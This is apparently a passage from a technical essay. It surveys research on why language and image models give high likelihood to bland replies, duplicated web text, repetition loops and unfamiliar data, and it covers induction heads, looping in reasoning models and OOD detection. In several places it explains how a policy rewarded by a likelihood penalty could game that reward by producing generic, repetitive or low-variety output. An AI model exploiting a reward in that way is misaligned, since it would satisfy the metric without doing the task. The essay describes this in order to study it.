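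Early neural chatbots had a similar problem with bland replies. *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models* (Li, Galley and colleagues, 2015) describes a model trained on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles. For the question "How old are you?", the model's top-ranked reply was "I don't know", with an average log-probability of −0.79 per token. "I'm fine" scored −1.06 and "Twenty-five" scored −1.64. These scores are averages per token, so shortness alone does not explain why the bland replies ranked higher.

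"I don't know" can answer almost any question, so it appears after many different lines in the training data. Li and colleagues found the phrase in 0.45% of their subtitle sentences, a high rate for such varied text. Each specific answer is rare. For example, the probability of giving an age is split among all possible ages. The phrase "I don't know" is also fixed, so "know" adds little surprisal after "I don't".

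*Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) points out that the relationship does not hold in reverse. A question makes "I don't know" likely, but "I don't know" gives almost no clue about what the question was. Li and colleagues therefore proposed choosing replies by mutual information, which measures how closely a reply is tied to a particular message. For a message S and a reply T, they maximized

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

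where p(T) is the reply's likelihood without the message and λ sets the strength of the correction.

Suppose "I don't know" has a 2% probability after a question about age and a 0.5% probability in general, while "Twenty-five" has probabilities of 0.5% and 0.005%. Likelihood alone favors "I don't know". With λ = 1, however, "Twenty-five" scores higher, at log 100 (about 4.6) compared with log 4 (about 1.4) for "I don't know".

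The correction works in the opposite direction to a likelihood penalty. If the penalty ignores the prompt, the two directly conflict. Most penalties would score an answer given its prompt, and that likelihood has two parts:

log p(T | S) = [log p(T | S) − log p(T)] + log p(T)

The log-likelihood of a reply given a prompt is the sum of two terms, one measuring how well the reply fits that prompt and the other measuring how common the reply is in general. A likelihood penalty rewards both, so a policy can improve its score by writing replies that would suit almost any prompt.

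On film dialogue, subtracting the general likelihood raised BLEU from 1.28 to 1.74 and increased the share of distinct word pairs almost fivefold. But fluent sentences also have high general likelihood, so subtracting it sometimes produced ungrammatical replies. Li and colleagues reduced this problem by subtracting it only for the first few words of each reply. Reversing the sign of a likelihood penalty is therefore not a safe fix by itself.

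### Boilerplate in web data

Generic replies are common because people use them in many situations. Other stock text is common on the web because someone copied it or a program generated it. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) searched four training sets for repeated text. One was C4, a collection of 360 million web documents. It contained one garbled 61-word passage about wedding design 61,036 times, even though C4's creators had already removed many repeated paragraphs.

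If every copy of that passage opened a document, a model that matched C4's frequencies would give its 61 words a total surprisal of about 8.7 nats, which a few words of ordinary prose could easily reach. Almost all of that surprisal comes from the opening words, because each word after them is nearly certain.

Many duplicates were templates. One pair of airline advertisements differed only in the places, dates and number of weekly flights. Another group in C4 contained 250,933 near-identical documents. Only a few details vary in a template, so most of its words add very little surprisal.

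Trained models assign higher probability to text that has near-copies in their training data. Lee and colleagues tested Transformer-XL, a language model trained on news sentences, on new examples. Its perplexity was 23.58 on sentences with no near-copy in the training data and 10.11 on those with one. The difference is about 0.85 nats per token, or 25 nats over 30 tokens. The gap was smaller for a model trained on full news articles, with a perplexity of 9.45 without a near-copy and 7.68 with one.

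They also trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on C4 with and without its duplicates. After one pass through the original data, 1.9% of the tokens the model generated without a prompt belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens copied from the training set. Removing duplicates reduced this to between 0.1% and 0.2%. When given the first 32 tokens of a duplicated training document, the model trained on the original data reproduced the rest almost exactly more than 40% of the time.

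Deduplication has since become common. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) lists GPT-3, Pythia and several large public datasets among the projects that used it, so newer base models probably give copied passages less of an advantage. Stock phrases are harder to remove, because the exact-match method Lee and colleagues used deletes only repeats of at least 50 tokens and so leaves a ten-token pleasantry in place. Keeping near-duplicates can also help when the repeated text is valuable, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024).

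### Noise, model error or length bias

A rare output can be the mode because there are many good wordings, but this doesn't explain why the rare output has any probability. For empty translations, researchers have suggested that the probability comes from noise in the training data, errors in the model or a bias toward short outputs.

In Europarl, a set of parliamentary proceedings widely used to train translation systems, 0.39% of the German–English pairs have German text on one side and nothing on the other. According to Yoshida's thesis, at that rate a perfectly trained model would, on average, assign an empty translation a higher probability than any good one once translating a sentence involved more than eight binary choices. Copied text can have the same effect. If 1% of training translations repeat the source sentence, a copy becomes the most probable output once a sentence has more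 than about 100 equally likely translations.

But a model can produce empty translations even when its training data contains none. In *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020) removed every empty translation from their training data. With a very wide beam search, 52.5% of their German–English translations were still empty.

They traced part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique that moves a little probability from the correct token to all the others. It lowered the average log-probability of correct translations from −0.40 to −0.51 per token. A correct 20-token translation then had a log-probability of about −10.2, lower than the −9.4 for an empty one. Without label smoothing, the correct translation would have scored higher, at about −8.0 compared with −8.9. But turning label smoothing off reduced empty outputs only to 43%.

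A larger part of the problem came from the end-of-text marker. The model used the same marker after sentences of every length, which gave some probability to ending immediately, even though no training example did so. When Shi and colleagues gave each length its own marker, empty outputs fell from 52.5% to 2.5%. This is strong evidence of model error, because the training data had not changed.

Yoshida's thesis partly defends the model by pointing out that Europarl also contains truncated translations, such as a full German sentence paired with the single word "And". Someone who had seen these examples shouldn't be too confident that a new sample would contain no empty translations, so giving them some probability may be a reasonable inference from the data. This argument is weaker for the story model that Yoshida and colleagues tested, because its fine-tuning data were much cleaner. The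 researchers attribute that model's empty modes to model error, probably left over from the original GPT-2.

Either noise or model error can produce a bad mode, so a bad mode alone doesn't show which is responsible. Eikema and Aziz recommend comparing a model's samples with its training data. In their comparison, the samples matched the data's sentence lengths reasonably well, while beam search outputs were usually too short. This is evidence against a large model error, but the comparison could easily miss a small one. In the German–English model of Shi and colleagues, an empty translation had a probability of about 1 in 12,000. An error of that size would barely affect average length, but it was enough to determine the mode for many sentences.

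Length bias is harder to separate from the effect of the number of possible wordings, since short outputs have fewer of them. Stahlberg and Byrne tried requiring translations to be longer than a quarter of the source sentence. Many of the most probable translations were then only slightly longer than that minimum, so ruling out empty outputs did not solve the problem of short ones. With Shi and colleagues' special markers, empty outputs nearly disappeared, but German–English translations were still about 26% shorter than the human ones.

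Fixing the exact length worked much better. Stahlberg and Byrne searched for the most probable translation with the same length as the human one, which scored 37.9 BLEU, compared with 37.0 for beam search. They could finish this search for only about half of the test sentences. Yoshida and colleagues looked at the most probable outputs of set lengths up to 12 tokens. Outputs were often cut off when the length was too short for the content, but were otherwise mostly fluent and relevant. All 30 randomly chosen examples from the story model were grammatical and fit the story. Others could develop this length restriction into a remedy.

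For translations and short story endings, then, most of the problem was that the output stopped too early. Length cannot explain the generic replies that scored highest on average log-probability per token, LLaMA's tendency to repeat whole prompts, or the likelihood trap in GPT-2's news continuations, which were all the same length.

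## Why repeated text is highly probable

A loop becomes probable as it repeats, unlike a stock answer, which is probable from its first word. Each copy of a sentence makes the next copy more likely, until the model assigns almost no probability to anything else. This effect, which researchers call self-reinforcement, can make a text highly probable even if nothing like it appears in the training data.

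### Self-reinforcement

*Learning to Break the Loop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2022) studied a 750-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia articles. The model generated text by greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token. Given the start of an article about a lunar crater, it wrote one new sentence, then repeated a second sentence about the crater's location over and over. In the human-written articles, only about 0.02% of sentences repeat the one before.

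To measure the effect, they took 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random tokens. They repeated each one 100 times, fed the result to the model and recorded the probability of every token in every copy. In all three groups, more than 90% of tokens were more probable in the second copy than in the first. After "I love oranges. I love", for example, "oranges" is usually more probable than it was after the first "I love", even though it has appeared only once. The probabilities kept rising with further copies and then leveled off.

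With repetition, the probability of initially more likely sentences rose faster and reached a higher maximum. Greedy decoding favors likely sentences, so it tends to produce the ones that loop most easily. A policy rewarded for likelihood would be pushed toward the same sentences.

The effect is at least as strong in larger models. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) gave LLaMA-7B repeated copies of the sentence "Answer is A". The probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1, so its surprisal fell from 3.5 nats to nearly 0. They then tested eleven models, from 125 million to 65 billion parameters, and repeating a sentence ten times greatly raised its probability in every one. Repetition raised the probability of even random token strings from near 0 to near 1. Random strings had gained less in the earlier experiment by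 Xu and colleagues, perhaps because their model was smaller and had much less training data.

Partial repetition can also make text more probable. Yan and colleagues kept two tokens of a random string fixed and replaced all the others in each copy. When the two tokens were adjacent, a few copies raised the probability of the second from about zero to 0.4. When other tokens separated them, the probability rose to about 0.2, and the size of the gap made little difference. A text that repeats a template and changes the details can therefore gain some of the advantage of exact repetition.

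### The falling cost of each copy

Suppose a 20-token sentence has a surprisal of 60 nats the first time it appears, or 3 nats per token. The second copy adds 14 nats and each later copy adds 1. For two or more copies, the total surprisal of n copies is

74 + (n − 2) nats

spread over 20n tokens.

| Copies | Tokens | Total surprisal (nats) | Nats per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 60 | 3.00 |
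| 2 | 40 | 74 | 1.85 |
| 5 | 100 | 77 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 200 | 82 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 122 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 2,000 | 172 | 0.09 |

As the loop repeats, its average surprisal falls toward 0.05 nats per token, which is the surprisal of a late copy divided by its length in tokens. At 1.5 nats per token, 2,000 tokens of ordinary prose would have a total surprisal of 3,000 nats, about 17 times the loop's total.

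The surprisal of the first sentence is averaged over all the copies, so the sentence's quality hardly affects the result. Suppose the sentence is 20 random tokens at 10 nats each, and later copies have the same surprisal as before. In a hundred copies, the first contributes 200 nats and the rest contribute 112, for an average of 0.16 nats per token. The text is several pages of repeated nonsense, but its average surprisal is about a tenth that of ordinary prose.

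Each repetition of a passage adds a little to the text's total surprisal, so a penalty on the total favors repetitive text only over other texts of similar length. A penalty on average surprisal, however, shrinks with each repetition.

Surprisal is also a code length, because the best possible code for a distribution P uses about −log₂ P(x) bits for a text x (one nat is about 1.44 bits). With the model's probabilities, a compression program could store the hundred copies in about 250 bits, or 31 bytes, while the ordinary prose would take about 540 bytes. In effect, the program stores the sentence once and then an instruction to repeat it. A likelihood penalty is therefore proportional to an output's compressed size under the base model, and repetition is one of the easiest ways to make a long text compress well. A useful answer usually contains information the question did not already imply,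 which increases its compressed size.

### Why expecting another copy is partly right

In the example, the second copy has a surprisal of only 14 nats, compared with 60 for the first. A good predictor would give the second copy about the same surprisal. Suppose one document in a million repeats its opening sentence until the end, as a faulty web page might, and that in every other document the same 20 tokens have only their original probability of coming next, e⁻⁶⁰. The probability of a second copy is then almost exactly one in a million, which is 13.8 nats.

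The predictor should start to predict repetition before the second copy is complete. Each matching token is about 20 times (e³) as likely in a repeating document as in one that doesn't repeat. Five matching tokens therefore multiply the odds of repetition by about 3 million, which outweighs the initial odds of a million to one against it. By the end of the second copy, the document is almost certainly a repeating one, and a third copy should get a probability close to 1. A predictor that gave a low probability to an eleventh copy after ten would do badly on such documents.

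Ordinary text supports a milder version of the same inference. Yan and colleagues examined 5.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia in windows of 1,024 tokens and found that the more often a token had already appeared in a window, the more likely it was to come next.

In *Repetition In Repetition Out*, Li, Lan and colleagues (2023) classified 300 Wikipedia passages containing repeated word pairs by the purpose of the repeat. Almost half of the repeats were grammatical, and the rest were split about equally between words tied to the topic and set phrases such as "pair of". When they hid the earlier occurrence from a GPT-2 model, the probability of the topic words dropped noticeably, while that of the other repeats barely changed. An article about generals' uniforms will mention generals again, and a model that can copy the word from earlier in the article predicts it better.

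The inference fails when the policy wrote the copies. Ten copies of a sentence in a web document are evidence about whatever produced the document, but in a policy's output they are evidence only of what the policy has been doing. The base model scores both kinds of text the same way, so it gives the next copy in a loop a high probability, as it would on a repetitive web page.

### Induction heads and repetition neurons

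Researchers have identified some of the components that copy earlier text in language models. Attention heads are the parts of a model that bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, describe a type called an induction head, which continues a pattern found earlier in the text. After the sequence A, B, …, A, it raises the probability of B. For example, after "I love oranges. I love", it raises the probability of "oranges".

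1. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each position, so the position of "oranges" now carries a sign that "love" came before it.
2. At the second "love", the induction head matches the current token against this information and puts most of its attention on "oranges". This step is known as prefix matching.
3. The head raises the score of "oranges" as the next token.

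These steps don't depend on meaning, so they work equally well on random tokens. This helps explain why the random strings in the repetition experiments became so probable. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behavior on repeated random sequences.

Induction heads are a small minority of attention heads. Crosbie and Shutova, in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* (2024), fed random sequences to Llama-3-8B and measured how much attention each head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token. About 3% of heads had an average score of at least 0.3, and a few reached 0.98.

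In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found other heads that copy whole words instead of single tokens and also support tasks such as translating a word. When the researchers disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly. A model blocked from copying exactly might therefore still repeat the same point in different words.

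Repetition also involves individual neurons in the feed-forward layers, which process each position after the attention heads have gathered information. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) collected 1,000 repetitive texts from Llama-3.1-8B and compared each neuron's average activity in the 30 tokens before repetition began with that in the 30 tokens after. The neurons whose activity rose most are called repetition neurons.

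They then disabled heads and neurons while the model did simple pattern-recognition tasks, such as learning from ten examples that XHXH follows a pattern and ZEWF does not. Disabling three or more of the top induction heads reduced its recognition of letter patterns by about 75%. Disabling up to 250 repetition neurons in the last layers reduced recognition by as much as 60%, but disabling those in earlier layers had much less effect.

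Doan and colleagues suggest that induction heads detect a pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which make the model repeat it. The results fit this sequence but don't establish it, because removing the heads and disabling the neurons damaged the same ability. Removing several heads also sometimes produced broken output, so part of the loss may be general damage. In the middle layers, disabling repetition neurons reduced repetitive writing with little loss of pattern recognition, which suggests that repetition and pattern recognition can be partly separated.

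Something other than copying may start a loop. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia-1.4B the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written passages and let it continue by greedy decoding. The model fell into a loop 82% of the time. They then put each repeated passage twice in a new prompt, which made the model produce the same loop by copying.

The two kinds of loop contained identical text, but the model's internal activity differed. In loops that arose naturally, the model's confidence was high from the start, and many attention heads each contributed a little. In the copied loops, confidence started low and rose sharply around the second repeat, and a few heads made most of the contribution. Two of the heads active in copied loops also became active in natural ones, but only after about two cycles. Perhaps natural loops start for another reason,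 and the copying mechanism takes over once there is text to copy.

The difference in early confidence is less informative than it looks, because Mahaut and Franzon kept only natural prompts that had led to loops, which selected for early confidence. The delayed activation of the shared heads is stronger evidence, though it shows only that the heads' activity correlates with the loop. In the smallest model they tested, with 70 million parameters, the two kinds of loop looked much more alike.

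### Training data or trained weights

Researchers disagree about why models learn to repeat. In *Neural Text Generation with Unlikelihood Training*, Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019) blamed the training objective, which is to make the corpus as probable as possible. In their model's greedy continuations, 43% of short word sequences were repeats, compared with 0.5% in human text. The word the model ranked most likely to come next had already appeared in the previous 128 words 62% of the time, compared with 49% for the true next word.

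Even a perfect predictor's top guesses are less varied than the text it predicts, just as the best guess for a coin weighted toward heads is always heads. The comparison of single words therefore does not prove that the model's probabilities were wrong.

Li and colleagues argue that models repeat themselves mainly because their training data contains repetition. They sorted the texts in five datasets by how often word pairs recurred, divided each dataset into six parts and trained a separate GPT-2 model on each part. Models trained on more repetitive text produced more repetitive text.

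They also randomly hid repeated phrases from the model's attention during training, so that it could not rely on them to predict later words. On Wikipedia articles, this cut the share of repeated word pairs in greedy output from 47.1% to 9.8%, while hiding the same number of random tokens reduced it only to 38.3%. The share in human text was 3.6%. But hiding repeated phrases also raised perplexity on real articles from 22.0 to 28.3, an increase in loss of about 0.25 nats per token, as expected if copying helps prediction.

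Li and colleagues regard self-reinforcement as a by-product of learning from repetitive data. Their intervention is good evidence that exposure to repetition matters, but it can't rule out an explanation based on copying circuits in the trained weights. A model rarely exposed to earlier repeats during training has little opportunity to develop those circuits, so the data may be the reason the weights contain them.

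Phrases that recur within a text, which Li and colleagues studied, can encourage copying, whereas training on the same texts many times can weaken it. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues found that such repeated training damaged copying more than other abilities. When repeated data made up 3% of the training tokens, prefix matching was as poor as in a model half the size, while overall prediction was only as poor as in a model about 13% smaller.

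In *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (September 2026), Vera Zúñiga compared 17 existing models using a simple test. The test starts with two random tokens, then repeatedly adds the most probable next token and drops the oldest. Some runs end up repeating one token forever. Vera Zúñiga counted how many of 96 starts did so for each model. Four of the models were similar in size and trained on the same corpus, a public collection called the Pile.

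| Model | Parameters | Runs ending at the most common final token | Runs ending at a token that repeats itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 160 million | 43% | 43% |
| GPT-Neo | 125 million | 46% | 5% |
| RWKV | 169 million | 47% | 0% |
| Mamba | 130 million | 57% | 0% |

A line break was the most common final token for both Pythia and RWKV, but only Pythia then kept producing line breaks. The contrast between Pythia and GPT-Neo held at larger sizes, up to 1 billion parameters for Pythia and 2.7 billion for GPT-Neo. Both are transformers, so a broad difference in architecture cannot explain the contrast. A version of Pythia trained on deduplicated data gave nearly the same result as the original (43% and 46% at 410 million parameters). That comparison is weak, though, because the deduplicated corpus was smaller and the model was trained on about one and a half passes through it.

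So on this measure, corpus and size do not determine how a model behaves. Vera Zúñiga cautions that the models also differed in details such as their tokenizers, training schedules and data order, any of which could be responsible. Of the families trained on the Pile, only Pythia showed the self-repeating pattern, although some families trained on other corpora also showed it. Comparing finished models also cannot overturn the results of an experiment that changed the training data.

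The test also differs greatly from ordinary writing. With a window of 16 tokens instead of two, self-repeating tokens disappeared in four of six models, and adding a nine-token prompt could change a model's classification. Because the number of token pairs is finite, any run that continues long enough must enter a cycle. A score of 0% therefore doesn't mean that a model avoids repetition, since it could be cycling through several tokens.

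If the base model has learned to predict further copies of repeated text, it will assign a high likelihood to loops, and the reason it learned this makes little difference to a likelihood penalty.

### Loops in reasoning models

Reasoning models write a long chain of thought before they answer, and many of them loop. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models on problems from the AIME, a mathematics contest for high-school students. They counted a response as looping if any sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. The table gives the results at temperature 0 (greedy decoding).

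| Model | Responses that looped |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 54% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | 4% |

Looping declined as the temperature rose toward 1.0 and had largely disappeared at the higher settings. Harder problems usually caused more looping. OpenThinker3-1.5B looped on 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% at the easiest. The Phi-4 models were an exception because they often solved a problem and then kept repeating that they were about to give the answer.

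The OpenThinker3 models learned from reasoning written by QwQ-32B but looped more often than it did. A perfect copy of QwQ-32B would loop no more often than the original, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping. They propose two ways such errors could cause loops and test both by training small transformers on a path-finding puzzle.

In the first case, the model cannot predict which step would make progress. Suppose the training examples move forward 70% of the time and restart 30% of the time, but the model cannot predict which of five paths is correct. It gives each path a probability of 14%, so restarting, at 30%, becomes the most probable choice. The same division of probability favors stock answers. With greedy decoding, the trained model often went back and forth between the start and the junction, and it solved only 5.5% of the puzzles,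 fewer than the 20% expected from guessing a path.

In the second case, several steps are equally good, but the model gives one a slightly higher probability and does so again when it returns to the same decision. In a version of the puzzle designed to test this, the model's top choice was the same on 80% of consecutive visits to the junction. The model solved 44% of the puzzles with greedy decoding and about 99% with random sampling.

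Self-reinforcement then makes loops harder to leave. When Pipis and colleagues replaced one training example in a thousand with a pure loop, the model's probability of restarting a loop rose toward 1 as the loop continued. Without those examples, the probability stayed roughly constant. Evidently, a model can learn from very few examples to expect endless repetition, as in the calculation with one repetitive document in a million.

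The puzzle is far simpler than real reasoning, but one of the contest problems offers some support. OpenThinker3-1.5B got stuck restating that two letters were in alphabetical order. In five new greedy attempts from the same point, it looped every time, while QwQ-32B escaped the loop every time. At a temperature of 0.7, GPT-5 found a useful insight in 1 of 50 continuations by the smaller model and 34 of 50 by QwQ-32B. This fits the idea that the smaller model gave too little probability to steps that make progress.

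Raising the temperature does not always solve the problem. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) reports on failed attempts at AIME problems by two of the same DeepSeek models. It counts a loop when a model repeatedly resumes from a line of reasoning it has already found to be wrong, even if the text differs. Loops appeared in 83% of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's failures under greedy decoding and 48% under nucleus sampling, which samples from the most probable tokens. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the shares were 52% and 38%.

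Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built 700 problems meant to provoke loops, such as long divisions and logical paradoxes. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B looped on 62% of them, while Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each looped on 5–7%. Neither of those two commercial models looped on the AIME problems. Newer models have since replaced both, so the rates may not hold for the strongest models of late 2026.

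Duan and colleagues found no significant relationship between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. In Duan and colleagues' figures, looping fell from 62% to 50% between the 7- and 32-billion-parameter versions of the DeepSeek Qwen models, but stayed between 27% and 31% across three sizes of Qwen3. Larger models may loop less within some families, while differences in training matter more between families.

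Base models rarely got stuck repeating statements but often repeated digits, and loops of digits persisted even at a temperature of 1.0. Loops of statements occurred mainly in reasoning models, which often restated the same idea in new words before repeating themselves exactly. In the 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, entropy dropped toward zero as soon as exact repetition began.

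## Generative models that give unfamiliar data high likelihood

Loops show that a text can be highly probable without resembling the training data. Image models also give high likelihood to unfamiliar data, even ordinary photographs that nobody designed to fool them, so the problem isn't limited to loops, which depend on copying. Researchers disagree about why image models do this, and only some of their explanations apply to text.

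A generative model learns the distribution of its training data, and a language model is a generative model of text. The simplest way to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) data with such a model is to choose a threshold t and accept an input x only if

log p(x) > t

Developers often set the threshold t so that 95% of new examples from the training source pass. Both this rule and a likelihood penalty rely on the assumption that unfamiliar data have low likelihood.

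Researchers usually measure a detector by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For a likelihood detector, this is the chance that a random unfamiliar example has lower likelihood than a random familiar one. A perfect detector scores 100% and guessing scores 50%. A score below 50% means that the unfamiliar example usually has the higher likelihood.

### House numbers and photographs

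In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues trained three types of model on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs of animals and vehicles. They then measured the likelihood these models assigned to images from SVHN, a set of house numbers photographed from the street. The first, Glow, converts an image into random noise by reversible steps, so the image's density can be calculated exactly. The second, PixelCNN, predicts an image one pixel at a time, much as a language model predicts tokens. The third, a variational autoencoder, passes the image through a compressed representation.

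All three gave the house numbers higher likelihood than the photographs, including those used in training. The table shows Glow's results in bits per dimension, the average code length for each pixel value. Fewer bits mean higher likelihood.

| Training images | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 photographs | New CIFAR-10 photographs | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | SVHN house numbers | 2.389 |
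| CIFAR-10 photographs | Images of a single color | 0.589 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | New Fashion-MNIST clothing | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST handwritten digits | 1.833 |

A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the average house-number image had a log-likelihood advantage of about 3,300 bits, or 2,300 nats. The gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging five separately trained models did not help either. A Glow model trained on house numbers instead did not give photographs a higher likelihood than house numbers.

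*Generalization and Memorization in Rectified Flow* (2026) reports the same bias toward simple images in rectified flows, a newer type of image generator.

### Lower variance

Nalisnick and colleagues attributed the result to how much the pixel values vary. Photographs and images of house numbers have similar average pixel values, but the values vary less in the house-number images. If a model's density peaks near the average, images whose pixel values stay close to it will receive higher likelihoods than typical training images.

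Suppose a model has learned a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, whose log density is −x²/2 plus a constant. Data from that distribution have an average log density 0.5 nats below the peak. Unfamiliar data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 average only 0.125 nats below it. The unfamiliar data's average is therefore higher by 0.375 nats per dimension, or about 1,150 nats over 3,072 dimensions.

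For a restricted version of Glow, a similar approximation predicts that images of house numbers will have higher likelihood than photographs, whatever parameters the model learns. It also implies that reducing an image's contrast should raise its likelihood. When Nalisnick and colleagues reduced contrast by moving pixel values toward middle gray, the likelihood of both photographs and house numbers rose.

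But the approximation treats each pixel separately and ignores how pixels vary together. In *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!*, Just and Ghosal (2019) give the example of a ball inside the hole of a ring. The ball has the same center as the ring and less spread, but the two do not overlap. Just and Ghosal found that photographs and house numbers are also easy to tell apart, since a neural network with only three hidden units correctly classified 95.6% of the photographs and 99.1% of the house numbers.

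They then fitted a normal distribution to the CIFAR-10 photographs, with a covariance for every pair of pixel values. Its likelihoods separated photographs from house numbers with an AUROC of 100%, so lower variance in each pixel doesn't always cause failure. But the same method reached only 86.5% on clothing and handwritten digits, and one much more flexible model scored 50%. In another type of model, a larger version fitted familiar data better, giving new clothing images higher likelihood, but was worse at detecting unfamiliar data (an AUROC of 73.5%, compared with 91.8% for the smaller version).

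Tokens have no mean or variance, so this calculation does not apply directly to text. The closest counterpart is the weighted coin, where replacing tails with heads brings a sequence closer to the most likely one.

### Simplicity

In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019), Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues proposed that likelihood mainly reflects how simple an image is. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and tested it on twelve sets of images. Single-color images had the highest likelihood, followed by handwritten characters and clothing on black backgrounds. Random noise had the lowest.

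To vary simplicity alone, they took images of random noise and averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single color. Likelihood rose as the blocks grew, although none of the images looked like a CIFAR-10 photograph.

They also measured each image's simplicity by its file size after standard image compression. For models trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation between likelihood and compressed size was below −0.9. Compressed size alone would have detected unfamiliar images about as well as the trained models did. The likelihood detector had an AUROC of 100% for random noise but 8.3% for house numbers. For single-color images, its AUROC was 2.4% with Glow and 0.6% with a version of PixelCNN.

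One reason may be that most of an image's likelihood comes from details that nearly all images share. In *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling*, Zhang, Zhang and McDonagh (2021) built a model that could use only the pixels within three positions of the one it was predicting. It generated images with consistent textures but no clear meaning. On new CIFAR-10 photographs it needed 3.25 bits per dimension, compared with 3.12 for a model that could use every earlier pixel. On images of house numbers, both models needed 2.13. Using more of the image therefore improved predictions only slightly for the CIFAR-10 photographs and not at all for house numbers.

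This explanation also applies to text, where low surprisal means a short code. Local detail probably matters in a similar way, because familiar and unfamiliar texts share spelling, grammar and common phrases.

### Variety

Simplicity is a property of one image or text, but a whole collection can also gain likelihood by being less varied. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, start from a standard identity. If data come from a distribution Q and the model is p, then

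average of log p(x) = −KL(Q‖p) − H(Q)

The KL divergence measures how badly the model matches the data, and the entropy H(Q) measures how varied the data are. A poor match lowers the average likelihood, but low entropy raises it. Unfamiliar data can therefore have a higher average likelihood than the training data, even when the model perfectly matches its training distribution.

Glow's results on house numbers illustrate both terms. Glow trained on house numbers needed only 2.057 bits per dimension to encode new ones, so their entropy can't be much more than that. Glow trained on photographs needed 2.389 bits per dimension to encode the same images. At least 0.33 bits of this, or about 1,000 bits per image, must come from the poor match between the model and the house numbers. Unfamiliarity lowered the likelihood of the house numbers, but they were so much less varied than photographs that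 the model still gave them a higher likelihood.

The identity also holds for discrete data such as text. Suppose a base model perfectly matches a varied set of answers with an entropy of 300 nats, so their average surprisal is also 300 nats. A policy that always gives one of 1,000 stock replies, each equally often, has an entropy of only 6.9 nats. If its KL divergence from the base model is 100 nats, the stock replies have an average surprisal of about 107 nats, which is 193 nats lower than that of the familiar answers.

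Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem show that when the average gap is large and varies little, few individual pairs go against it. In this example, if the difference in surprisal between a random familiar answer and a random stock reply has a standard deviation of 40 nats, the stock reply is the more likely of the two in at least 95% of pairs. A designer who rewards likelihood therefore also rewards a policy for giving less varied answers.

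### High density outside the typical set

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues later argued, in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019), that the house numbers lie outside the model's typical set. They illustrated this with a normal distribution over images, centered on an all-gray image. The gray image has the highest density, but random samples never look like it. With 3,072 dimensions, nearly all samples lie about 55 standard deviations from the center, where the log density is about 1,500 nats lower.

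Trained models show a similar pattern. A model trained on Fashion-MNIST clothing images gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but researchers never saw it generate one. The CIFAR-10 model also did not generate images that looked like house numbers. A detector that rejects only inputs with low likelihood misses such images because their likelihood is high.

This explanation also applies to text, since the most probable output is rarely typical when outputs are long. But a typicality test can miss unfamiliar data whose likelihood is ordinary. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem note that the lower entropy of unfamiliar data can offset its worse match to the model, leaving the average likelihood unchanged.

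*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (2020) notes that a typicality test needs a sequence of independent values, which may be too hard to extract from real data with an imperfect model. It proposes another test that works well on the earlier image comparisons. It concludes that the failures of likelihood are not clear evidence that the models are badly calibrated.

### Errors in the model

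Other researchers do blame the models. *Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection with Batch Normalization* (2019) gives a simple example in which the best-fitting normal distribution peaks at 0, a value highly atypical of the data. This can happen when the data form two clusters, one on each side of 0, because a single bell curve covering both clusters has its peak in the gap between them.

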